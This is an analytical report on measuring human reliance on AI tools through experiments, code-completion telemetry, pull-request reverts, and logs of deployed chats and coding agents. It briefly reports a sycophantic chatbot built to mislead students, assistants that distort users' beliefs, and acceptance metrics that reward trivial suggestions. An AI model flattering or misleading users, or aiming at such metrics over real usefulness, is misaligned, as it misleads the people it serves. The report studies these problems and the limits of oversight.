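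Agreement also doesn't rule out a shared bias. The main coder had designed the experiment, built the chatbots and run the sessions. Bo and colleagues argue that this experience helped the coder interpret complicated behavior, and they added a second coder who had observed only two sessions. But both coders could expect the sycophantic chatbot to mislead people, and its replies would have revealed which chatbot a student was using. Coders could partly avoid this bias by judging each code change without seeing the conversation.

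The experiment probably shows a stronger effect than ordinary use would. The researchers encouraged students to begin with their own theories because, in pilots, the two chatbots behaved alike when people simply asked what was wrong with the code. The less sycophantic chatbot also received a list of misconceptions, which made it unusually good at correcting them.

### When quality is a matter of taste

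Episode coding works for a faulty program because an expert can say which fixes are right. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied tasks that have no such standard of correctness. Their 162 participants worked with a language model to recreate an image, write a persuasive message to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Some participants believed their model was more advanced than it was, and others believed it was less advanced.

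GPT-5 graded the results, and human raters graded a sample of them. The human raters' scores correlated at only about 0.30. GPT-5 agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other, which is not very reassuring given how little they agreed. If two raters correlate at 0.30, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of about 0.56, and reaching 0.80 takes roughly ten raters. This assumes that the raters share some idea of quality and differ only by chance. If they have different senses of humor, adding raters will make the average more stable but not more correct.

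Noisy grades can still reveal differences between large groups. Participants with better models received higher grades, whatever they believed about the model. But the grades are far too unreliable to show whether a particular person was right to keep a particular joke.

Morabito and colleagues also used a model to label each message to the assistant as collaborative or directive. Its agreement with human annotators was low (a kappa of 0.27), while the humans agreed moderately with each other (0.51 on a similar measure). The researchers argue that labeling errors can only hide differences between the groups, because the classifier was not given participants' beliefs about their model. This is true if the errors are random. But on the humor task, people who overestimated their model wrote shorter messages. If the classifier tends to mislabel short messages, its errors could create a difference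 between the groups.

The clearest evidence about reliance came from comparing participants' text with the model's. On the humor task, people who overestimated their model submitted phrases closer to its wording (average similarity 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) than people who underestimated it (0.17). The first group evidently used more of the model's text, but it is unclear whether they used too much, because both groups' phrases received similar grades and the human raters barely agreed on which ones were funny.

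## Code-assistant telemetry: acceptance, survival and edit distance

Companies that make programming tools can observe far more people than researchers can in any experiment, and those people are doing their own work. But nobody plants errors in that work or knows which code is correct, so the companies track what happens to each suggestion instead. Most of the published research is about code completion. A tool such as GitHub Copilot shows a possible continuation of the code in gray text, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it. The tool sends its maker a record of these events, called telemetry.

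### From request to surviving code

Many later studies borrow their measures from *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, who worked at GitHub, matched four weeks of telemetry from 2,047 early Copilot users with those users' answers to a productivity survey.

| Event | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Opportunity: the tool's rules allow a suggestion at this point in the code | 13,085 |
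| Display: the suggestion appears on the screen | 1,872 |
| Acceptance: the programmer adds it to the file | 504 |
| Mostly unchanged ten minutes later | 382 |
| Completely unchanged ten minutes later | 241 |

When the tool has an opportunity to show a suggestion, it first sends the surrounding code to a language model. If the programmer moves on before the model is ready, the tool drops the request and displays nothing.

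Four measures follow from these events:

- **Acceptance rate** is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number displayed. Here it is 504/1,872, or 27%.
- **Characters accepted** gives long suggestions more weight than short ones. These users accepted an average of 25,870 characters each, about 51 per accepted suggestion.
- **Share of code written by completion** is the number of characters that completion inserts divided by all the characters written. It is the main quality measure at JetBrains, a maker of programming software, according to de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*.
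- **Survival** is the share of accepted suggestions that are still in the code after a set time, either unchanged or mostly unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues count a suggestion as mostly unchanged if its edit distance from the later text is below 33%.

As with the leaflet, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 241 suggestions that survived unchanged are 48% of those accepted, 13% of those displayed and 2% of the opportunities.

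Acceptance is also an uncertain sign of reliance, because telemetry doesn't show what the programmer would have written alone. Shraddha Barke and colleagues, whose work de Moor and colleagues cite, found that some programmers know what they want to write and use completion to write it faster, while others use it to get ideas about how to proceed. Someone in the first group who presses Tab may only be saving keystrokes on a line they had already decided to write.

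A programmer can also use a suggestion without accepting it. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, give the example of a suggestion that reminds a programmer of the function they were trying to recall but gets the details wrong. The programmer types the function by hand, and the telemetry records a rejection.

### Acceptance and perceived productivity

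Ziegler and colleagues studied which telemetry measure best reflected how productive Copilot made people feel. They averaged each person's agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot," and correlated that average with the telemetry measures.

| Measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of displayed suggestions | 0.17 |
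| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of accepted suggestions | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of accepted suggestions | 0.00 |

The researchers had expected survival to do better, since a suggestion that someone accepts and then deletes has wasted their time. In hindsight, they argue, a suggestion that needs changes can be more useful as a template than a correct but obvious line. The number of suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes correlated more clearly with perceived productivity, at 0.16 to 0.18, when the researchers divided it by displayed suggestions, opportunities or hours of use. These rates also rise when people accept more suggestions, so they partly measure acceptance.

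Even the strongest correlation, 0.24, is weak, with acceptance rates accounting for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. The correlation could arise because good suggestions make people productive, or because people who like the tool both accept more suggestions and give it better ratings. Only about 12% of the 17,420 users who received the survey gave answers that the researchers could match to telemetry, and these users may have been more enthusiastic than the rest.

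Perceived productivity may also differ from actual productivity. De Moor and colleagues cite an experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers thought AI made them about 20% faster when it made them about 20% slower. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that a programmer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident will probably not be especially productive.

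Acceptance rates depend on the people as well as the suggestions. Among American users, the rate was 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% on weekends. The hour itself made little difference. People accepted more when they usually worked, and those who mostly worked on weekends accepted more in general. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) likewise found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. If a company's acceptance rate rises after an update, the company may have gained more users who accept readily. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions would rule this out.

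### Accepting first and checking later

Telemetry records when someone presses Tab but not what they were thinking. To find out, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers spend up to about 20 minutes on a task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their screen and labeled what they had been doing between successive telemetry events, choosing from 12 activities called CodeRec User Programming States (CUPS).

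Programmers spent 22% of the average session thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. But in 61 of the labeled segments, they were "deferring thought," or accepting a suggestion intending to check it later. Some did this to see the code in the editor's usual colors instead of gray. Others were accepting a series of single lines that they could judge only as a whole.

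Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before verifying them, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. In about half of these cases of delayed verification, they checked the code immediately after accepting it. Counting this later checking raised the average time spent verifying such suggestions from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds.

A quick press of Tab is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, since the programmer may trust the suggestion or may want to read it properly after accepting it. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that checking suggestions after accepting them inflates acceptance rates, and recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions remain in the code after, say, ten minutes. The Clover study partly addressed this problem by counting an immediate edit after Tab as a rejection.

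The labels also helped to predict acceptance. *When to Show a Suggestion?*, a follow-up paper by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), reports that a model using telemetry alone correctly predicted 62% of these programmers' decisions, compared with 84% when it also had the labels. Some of this improvement is circular, because "deferring thought" applies by definition only to accepted suggestions, and participants chose labels after making their decisions. The comparison still suggests that acceptance depends on things that ordinary telemetry doesn't record, such as whether the programmer was looking at the suggestion.

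### Leaving out deleted suggestions

Ansible Lightspeed is a code completion tool for Ansible, a language for automating the setup and management of computers. Users describe a task in words and press Enter, and the tool suggests several lines of code. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) compared the suggestions that people accepted with the later contents of their files. This analysis covered only the 3,910 people, out of 10,696, who used the tool on more than one day.

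| What happened to the suggestion | Number | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 21,161 | 34.1% |
| Accepted and left unchanged | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted, with less than half of it edited | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted, with small edits that changed the module name | 306 | 0.5% |
| Accepted, with half or more of it edited | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted, then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |

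Users accepted 65.9% of suggestions by the usual definition. Sahoo and colleagues propose a "strong acceptance rate" that counts only the second and third rows, which gives 49.1%. Most of the difference comes from suggestions that users accepted and then deleted. The researchers suggest that some users accepted them because the gray text was hard to read and deleted them after a closer look, as one would expect from the CUPS study. Other users may have been trying out different descriptions and discarding the results.

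The module name has its own rule because it determines what a task does, and the settings below it depend on it. This rule improves on measuring only how much text changed, but it can misclassify harmless edits. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of these they shortened a full name such as "ansible.builtin.debug" to "debug," which refers to the same module. Such errors have little effect on the overall figure because only 306 suggestions failed the test on the module name alone.

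Lightspeed's rate of 49.1% is much higher than Copilot's 27%, even under a stricter definition, but this doesn't show that people rely on Lightspeed more. Lightspeed users see a suggestion after they have described what they want, while Copilot offers one whenever a programmer pauses. Leaving out people who tried Lightspeed for only a day may also have raised its rate, because those who found its suggestions useless had little reason to return.

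### Working out an edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. This version is also known as Levenshtein distance. Suppose a tool suggests the line

`return total / count`

and the programmer changes it to

`return total / len(xs)`.

The first 15 characters, including spaces, are the same in both. Turning "count" into "len(xs)" takes seven edits, five substitutions and two insertions. Keeping the shared letter *n* doesn't lower the total, because changing "cou" to "le" takes three edits and changing "t" to "(xs)" takes four.

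The suggestion has 20 characters, so the edit distance is 7/20, or 35%, and the line fails the 33% limit. If `count` already holds the number of items in the list `xs`, both lines calculate the same average.

Now suppose the programmer changes only the division sign:

`return total * count`.

This takes one edit, or 5%, so the suggestion counts as mostly unchanged, even though the line now multiplies instead of dividing. If the suggestion was wrong, the programmer has caught a serious mistake but appears in the telemetry to have accepted the suggestion almost as it was.

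The denominator can change the result here too. The edited line in the first example has 22 characters, and 7/22 is 32%, which passes. Ziegler and colleagues don't say which length they divide by. Sahoo and colleagues use a different method, which finds the longest stretch the two texts share and then repeats the search on either side of it. Their 50% limit is therefore not directly comparable with Copilot's 33%.

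Telemetry can count moved code as rewritten or deleted. If a programmer moves a 20-character line from the top of a 100-character suggestion to the bottom, the edit distance can be as high as 40, because the move counts as 20 deletions and 20 insertions. At that distance, the suggestion would fail the 33% limit even though every character is still there. If the programmer moves the whole suggestion to another file, software that checks only the original location will count it as deleted. The Lightspeed data include at least 211 cases of users changing a suggestion's module level while reorganizing their code. Sahoo and colleagues consider such suggestions incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

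Formatting tools cause a similar problem because they change spaces and line breaks automatically. If one adds four spaces to the start of each line in a ten-line suggestion, it makes 40 edits. If the lines average 20 characters, the edit distance is about 20%, and the suggestion counts as mostly unchanged. If they average ten characters, the edit distance is about 40%, and the suggestion no longer counts as mostly unchanged, even though the programmer has done nothing and the code works as before.

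Researchers can avoid counting formatting changes as edits by running both versions of the code through the same formatting tool before comparing them. They can also compare the parts of the program instead of its characters. Sahoo and colleagues partly did this by separating the name of each setting from its value, and found that most small edits changed only values. Many of these values were probably details the assistant could not have known, such as a user's own variable names. But a wrong value can also be a serious error, so someone who understands the task still has to judge which edits mattered.

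Edit distance has the same weakness in ordinary writing. If the volunteer at the tenants' advice service corrects "two months" to "three months" in a 500-character paragraph, she makes four single-character edits, or 0.8% of the paragraph's length. Rewriting the paragraph in a friendlier tone would take far more edits, even if she kept the wrong notice period. Programmers can at least run their code to see whether an edit changed what it does.

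### How long to wait

Survival also depends on when researchers look. The Copilot study checked each accepted suggestion four times, with these average results per user:

| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

More than a third of accepted suggestions had changed within 30 seconds, most of them only slightly. A window this short would miss many of the deferred checks in the CUPS study, especially when a programmer accepts several lines before reading them together. It would also miss mistakes that are found only when someone runs the program.

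A longer window catches more of these corrections, but it also includes edits unrelated to the suggestion's quality, such as renaming a variable throughout the file or rewriting the code to solve the problem another way. Ziegler and colleagues expect that after a while, the suggestion simply becomes part of the code. Elapsed time can also mislead if the programmer stops working. A suggestion accepted just before lunch will survive for an hour without anyone looking at it. It would be better to count only the time someone spends working on the file.

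The right window depends on the purpose. Thirty seconds is enough to detect that someone accepted a suggestion in order to read it and then removed it, but finding out whether the code was any good may take months.

### When acceptance becomes a target

A measure of what users do can become misleading once a company tries to raise it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

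Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that the acceptance rate can rise without any change in the code programmers end up with. Suppose programmers accept 30 of every 100 two-line suggestions. If the tool shows one line at a time instead, the 30 accepted suggestions become 60. There are still 70 rejections, because a programmer who rejects the first line never sees the second. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 60/130, or 46%, but the resulting code is the same.

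Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tested whether selecting suggestions to maximize acceptance would favor short ones. They trained a model on telemetry from 535 programmers to predict whether someone would accept a suggestion. They then took 164 Python problems with known solutions and cut off each solution at every possible point, from the first word or symbol to the end. They used the model to estimate how likely programmers were to accept each version. Ideally, the complete solution would have scored highest.

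When the model was given at least the first line of the solution, the suggestion it rated most likely to be accepted was within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the problems. For at least 40 of them, it was a single word or symbol. When the model was given only the description of the problem, its predictions didn't clearly favor any length. Mozannar and colleagues note that the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short. The experiment also tested the model's predictions, so it doesn't show what programmers would have accepted.

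A company can also raise the acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that people will probably reject. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that their model could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers would have rejected 91.3%. They estimate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but expect 45.6% to be too high. The rate calculated from their other figures is about 38%. Of every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5. The model would have hidden 52.9, including 4.6 that programmers would have accepted, leaving 17.9 accepted out of 47.1 displayed. The acceptance rate would rise by more than two-thirds, while the number of accepted suggestions would fall by about a fifth.

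JetBrains found a similar pattern when it tested such filters on real users. Its researchers compared users who had a filter with users who did not:

| Relative change with the filter | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% |

The drops in the share of code were not statistically significant, and each test had fewer than 300 users. But a different filter, which blocked some suggestions before they were generated, raised acceptance by 2.7% and lowered the share of code by 2.4% in a test with about 3,500 users.

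Hiding bad suggestions may well help programmers. In the Java test, it reduced explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape, by 37%. But it also makes the acceptance rate a misleading measure of reliance. In these tests, the acceptance rate rose by a third to a half, while people probably got slightly less of their code from the tool.

Companies now combine several measures. GitHub also optimizes for the number of suggested characters that programmers accept and keep, and reports a 20% increase. Splitting a suggestion in two doesn't raise this count, although wordier code might. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi propose a score that combines the quality of suggestions with their timing. They treat a suggestion as wanted if the programmer asked for it, even if the programmer then rejects it.

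Managers' dashboards are often simpler. Datadog's *GitHub Copilot*, the documentation for a monitoring product, lists acceptance rates and counts of lines suggested and accepted, broken down by team and programming language. The product also reports whether code changes were "AI-assisted based on daily user activity." If this means a change counts as assisted whenever its author used Copilot that day, the figure will include code that people wrote without Copilot.

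### Reverts

Many programmers now have AI tools write whole changes instead of single lines. A natural way to measure this work is to track what happens to each pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code. If the change causes trouble, the team can undo (revert) it, usually with another pull request.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and active developers were opening an average of 44 each per month, up from 21 in early 2025.

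Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, about half of pull requests received an approval without comment. Such an approval is ambiguous in the same way as the volunteer's unedited paragraph, and so is a person's approval of an AI agent's action.

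Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, even though review was thinner. For several reasons, this may not mean that the AI's code was as good as the code people used to write.

One is dilution, where reverts increase but total pull requests increase faster. He et al. estimate that, as developers' use of AI grew, their total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8 and their number of reverts by 1.4. A team that used to open 100 pull requests a month, five of them reverts, would now open 180, seven of them reverts. The share of reverts would fall from 5% to 3.9%, even though the team has to undo more changes.

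The study also counts reverts, meaning pull requests that undo earlier ones, which is different from tracking whether a particular change was later undone. Pull requests with the AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. This is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code, because someone may revert a bad AI-written change without using AI. The bad change then counts as an AI-authored pull request that is not a revert, and the pull request reverting it counts as a revert without AI.

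A revert also happens only if someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change instead of fixing it. In simplified form,

revert rate = share of changes with a serious error × share of those errors noticed × share of noticed errors undone.

Suppose 10% of changes have a serious error, and people notice 60% of those errors and undo 30% of the ones they notice. The revert rate is then 1.8%. If the error rate doubles to 20% but people notice only 30% of the errors, the revert rate is still 1.8%.

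This could plausibly happen when review becomes less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in review in another set of pull requests. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests without AI. Fewer comments could mean that the code had fewer problems or that reviewers were missing more of them.

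Teams can also correct mistakes without reverting code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold as AI use increased, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers can't tell whether these fixed old errors or new ones. In the one or two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because they could not see whether the fixes concerned the same files.

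He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If AI had made the code obviously worse, reverts would probably have risen faster than they did. But a revert rate doesn't measure correctness. Although a high rate is a reason to investigate, a low rate is reassuring only if people are still looking for errors. A company could estimate how many errors get through by having experts closely examine a random sample of merged changes, including ones nobody has complained about.

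## Records of deployed chats and agent sessions

A chat assistant has no equivalent of the Tab key that programmers press to accept a code suggestion. When the volunteer at the tenants' advice service gets an answer about notice periods, her next message may be the only sign of what she thought of it. To quantify such messages, researchers choose a unit to count, write a codebook that defines each behavior, have a language model label every unit, and audit a sample of the labels.

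The unit of counting matters as much as the denominator did for the leaflet. If the volunteer gets six answers in one conversation and questions one of them, her rate of questioning is 17% when counted by answer and 100% when counted by conversation.

### Accepting, checking and challenging

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 pairs, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations in two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share publicly, and the ones they analyzed came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded.

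A language model read each pair, along with some of the preceding conversation, and gave it one of four labels:

| Label | What the user does next | Example after "Landlords must give two months' notice" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Proceeds without visibly questioning the answer | "Now draft the leaflet" |
| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation without offering another answer | "Which law says that?" |
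| Challenging | Says the answer is wrong, or proposes a correction or alternative | "I think it's three months" |
| Not qualifying | Doesn't engage with a claim that could be checked, or is too ambiguous to tell | "ok" |

A message that asks for a source and also proposes a correction counts as challenging, whether or not the correction is right.

About 75% of the pairs (368,644) qualified. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these, a share Biswas and Lin call the scrutiny rate. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. As a share of all pairs, it would be about 22%.

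The "accepting" label needs the most care because it includes users who checked the answer elsewhere. The volunteer might open the statute in another tab, find that the assistant was right, and come back to ask for a draft, which the model would label "accepting." If she found that the assistant was wrong, she would probably come back with a correction, which counts as challenging. Checks outside the chat therefore tend to show up only when the user finds a mistake, and a more accurate assistant would receive fewer challenges even if people checked it just as often. A chat log would have shown none of the website visits in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. So users did not necessarily trust the other 71% of answers blindly.

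The study also leaves out answers that nobody replied to. Someone who asks one question, reads the answer and acts on it therefore contributes no pair, although this may be a very common way to rely on a chatbot.

Biswas and Lin then tested whether the wording of an answer was related to what users did next. They compared the number of checks per acceptance for answers with and without a given feature, adjusting for topic, answer length, model and position in the conversation. For language expressing uncertainty, such as "may be," the ratio was 1.10. If users normally check 15 answers for every 100 they accept, they would check 16.5 when the answer sounds uncertain. The same comparison for challenges gave a ratio of 1.04. Uncertainty was the only feature more clearly linked to one of these responses than the other, and the difference was small (1.10/1.04, or 1.06). The difference was larger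 in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where users checked uncertain answers slightly more (1.08) and challenged them less (0.86), a ratio of 1.26.

These associations don't show that people check answers because the model admits uncertainty. A model may express more uncertainty about difficult or disputed questions, whose answers people would question anyway. Wording also predicted individual users' behavior poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, predictions based on features of the answer scored 0.55, while those based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59.

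Differences between conversations mattered more. Among conversations with at least five qualifying pairs, the top tenth had scrutiny rates of about 71% or higher. After questioning one answer, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. But this gap mostly disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared answers within the same conversation, with estimates from −2.9 to +7.6 points depending on the method. Some conversations contain more questioning throughout, perhaps because of the user or the subject.

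### Auditing the labels

To audit the labels, one person coded 650 pairs without seeing how the model had labeled them. Estimated precision, the share of the model's labels that the coder agreed with, was 0.89 for checking, 0.92 for challenging and 0.81 for accepting.

Biswas and Lin do not estimate recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, so the scrutiny rate is quite uncertain. The model labeled 71.3% of the qualifying pairs as accepting, and the coder judged 19% of those labels wrong, or 13.5% of all qualifying pairs. If users were checking or challenging in all of these, the true scrutiny rate could be as high as 42%. If they were doing so in none of them, and the pairs that the model wrongly labeled "checking" or "challenging" were really acceptances, the rate would be about 26%.

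There is also no estimate of agreement between human coders, because there was only one. A message like "Why two months?" could be a request for evidence or plain curiosity. A second coder might classify such messages differently, which would change the precision figures.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) audited their labels more fully in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and looked for "pushback," where the user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that it failed. Two researchers independently labeled 90 messages and agreed well (a kappa of 0.83). They then settled their disagreements and tested several language models against the final labels for 100 messages. The model they chose, partly because it was cheap, matched the final label for 67 messages when choosing among four labels, and for 79 when only separating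 pushback from everything else.

This audit shows that people can apply the codebook consistently and that the model is less reliable. It also shows that a single accuracy figure can leave a wide range of possible results. Baumann and colleagues report that users of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, pushed back after about 46% of prompts. If the model is wrong 21% of the time and all its errors are false alarms, the true rate is 25%. If all its errors are misses, the true rate is 67%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably closer to 46%, but readers need to know which labels the model confuses. Baumann and colleagues publish that information and warn against taking the labels at face value.

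The 46% pushback rate is not comparable with the 28.7% scrutiny rate. Pushback includes changing one's mind about what the agent should do, but not asking for evidence without objecting. People can also test code and report that it failed, which they can't do with most chatbot answers.

### The AI Fluency Index

Companies have far more conversations than the public collections do. For the AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, studied 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. The index is based on 24 behaviors that Anthropic considers signs of skilled AI use. Only 11 are visible in a chat, and a Claude model judged whether each of these appeared in each conversation. The other 13, such as being honest with others about AI's role in one's work, happen outside the chat.

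In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more direction but questioned the results less:

| Behavior | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
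| Refining the work over several messages | +9.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |

Anthropic offers three explanations for the drop in questioning. Users may see a polished result and assume it is finished. The tasks may depend less on facts; someone designing a web page, for example, cares more about how it looks and works. Or users may evaluate the result outside the chat, by running the program or showing the document to a colleague.

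The data can't separate these explanations, but the third is plausible for code, because running a program is often a better test than asking the assistant about it. It is harder to assume that users check documents outside the chat. Reporting programs and documents separately would help, because a drop in fact-checking means something different for a legal letter than for a game.

Anthropic also found that users who refined their work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, and it advises people to keep the conversation going. Length may explain some of this difference, since a longer conversation gives users more chances to question an answer at least once. Measuring the rate of questioning per answer would avoid this problem. Conversations with artifacts involved more refining, so the drop in questioning in those conversations might look larger if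 conversations of equal length were compared.

Such labels are hard to check because Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading the conversations they analyze with its research tool, Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for each conversation, and the researcher sees only totals and descriptions of groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. It recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable." It adds that the tool's published accuracy figures concern the topics of conversations, so they aren't evidence that labels for people's behavior are accurate.

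Researchers can compare the labels with other records if the product keeps them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Telemetry confirmed that code had changed in over 90% of the sessions that a model had labeled as creating or modifying code. No telemetry records whether a user questioned an argument, so researchers can't check labels for that behavior this way.

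Rare behaviors need especially accurate labels. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a model rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Each severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, a model that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 1,000 would produce at least as many false flags as correct ones.

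### Automatic approval and interruptions

An AI agent can take actions, such as editing files or running commands, as well as write text. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action. Users could switch on automatic approval instead, and could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users on their use of automatic approval and interruptions. In this study, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

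| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise the agent differently as they get used to it. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that people stop supervising with experience, and one who saw only the second might conclude that they become more watchful.

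Interruptions could double without any change in how closely people watch. Suppose a developer objects to something in one turn out of ten, and declining a request doesn't count as an interruption. When she approves actions by hand, she declines the action before it happens. When approval is automatic, she has to interrupt. If the share of her turns with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the share of all her turns that she interrupts rises from 2% to 4%, although she objects just as often.

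Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but the rise is weaker evidence that experienced users watch more closely. As Anthropic acknowledges, they may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as the user supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user already had enough help to continue alone.

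Turns without an interruption are just as ambiguous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. But the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and many users may prefer to wait and judge the result. The SWE-chat sessions support this, since Claude Code users there interrupted about 4.5% of turns but pushed back about ten times as often in their next message. A measure of oversight that counted only interruptions would miss most of the objections users expressed.

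Approval rates depend heavily on what the agent asks for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of proposed plans.

Anthropic sees single actions rather than whole sessions for agents that other companies build on its models. Claude labeled 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones as having some human involvement. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its checks found that Claude sometimes labeled actions this way when no human was involved. An agent that sorts customer emails, for instance, handles text written by people who aren't supervising it. The figures could also miss supervision, since a person may review the agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

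### Who ends up in the records

Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users doesn't follow the same people over time, so its figures could reflect some mixture of people learning to trust the agent and cautious people leaving. Suppose half of all new users never use automatic approval and the other half use it in 40% of their sessions, for an average of 20% per user. If everyone in the first half stops using the product, the average rises to 40%, although nobody who remains has changed their behavior. Tracking the same users from their first session would separate the two effects.

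The experienced users are also unusual. The comparison, which Anthropic published in February 2026, covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so a user would have had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750.

Public collections select people in other ways. ShareChat contains only conversations that someone thought worth sharing. SWE-chat covers developers who installed a tool that logs their sessions and publishes them alongside their code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. If a developer throws away everything the agent wrote, the session never enters the collection. A language model rated the success of the sessions in SWE-chat at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the true average would be 66 if 10% of all sessions were abandoned failures that scored zero and were missing from the collection, and 51 if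 30% were.

Between April and September 2026, the SWE-chat collection grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that developers kept in their projects rose from 44% to 59%. Better agents could explain the increase, but so could a different mix of developers, tools and projects.

Separate studies may also share data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from another tool that developers use to export their sessions. Agreement between this study and the SWE-chat study would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated samples.

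Records of the same product can give different results. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call this difference surprising, but their examples suggest that they counted only questions the agent asked through a special tool, which would leave out questions in its ordinary replies. The two studies also covered different developers and tasks.

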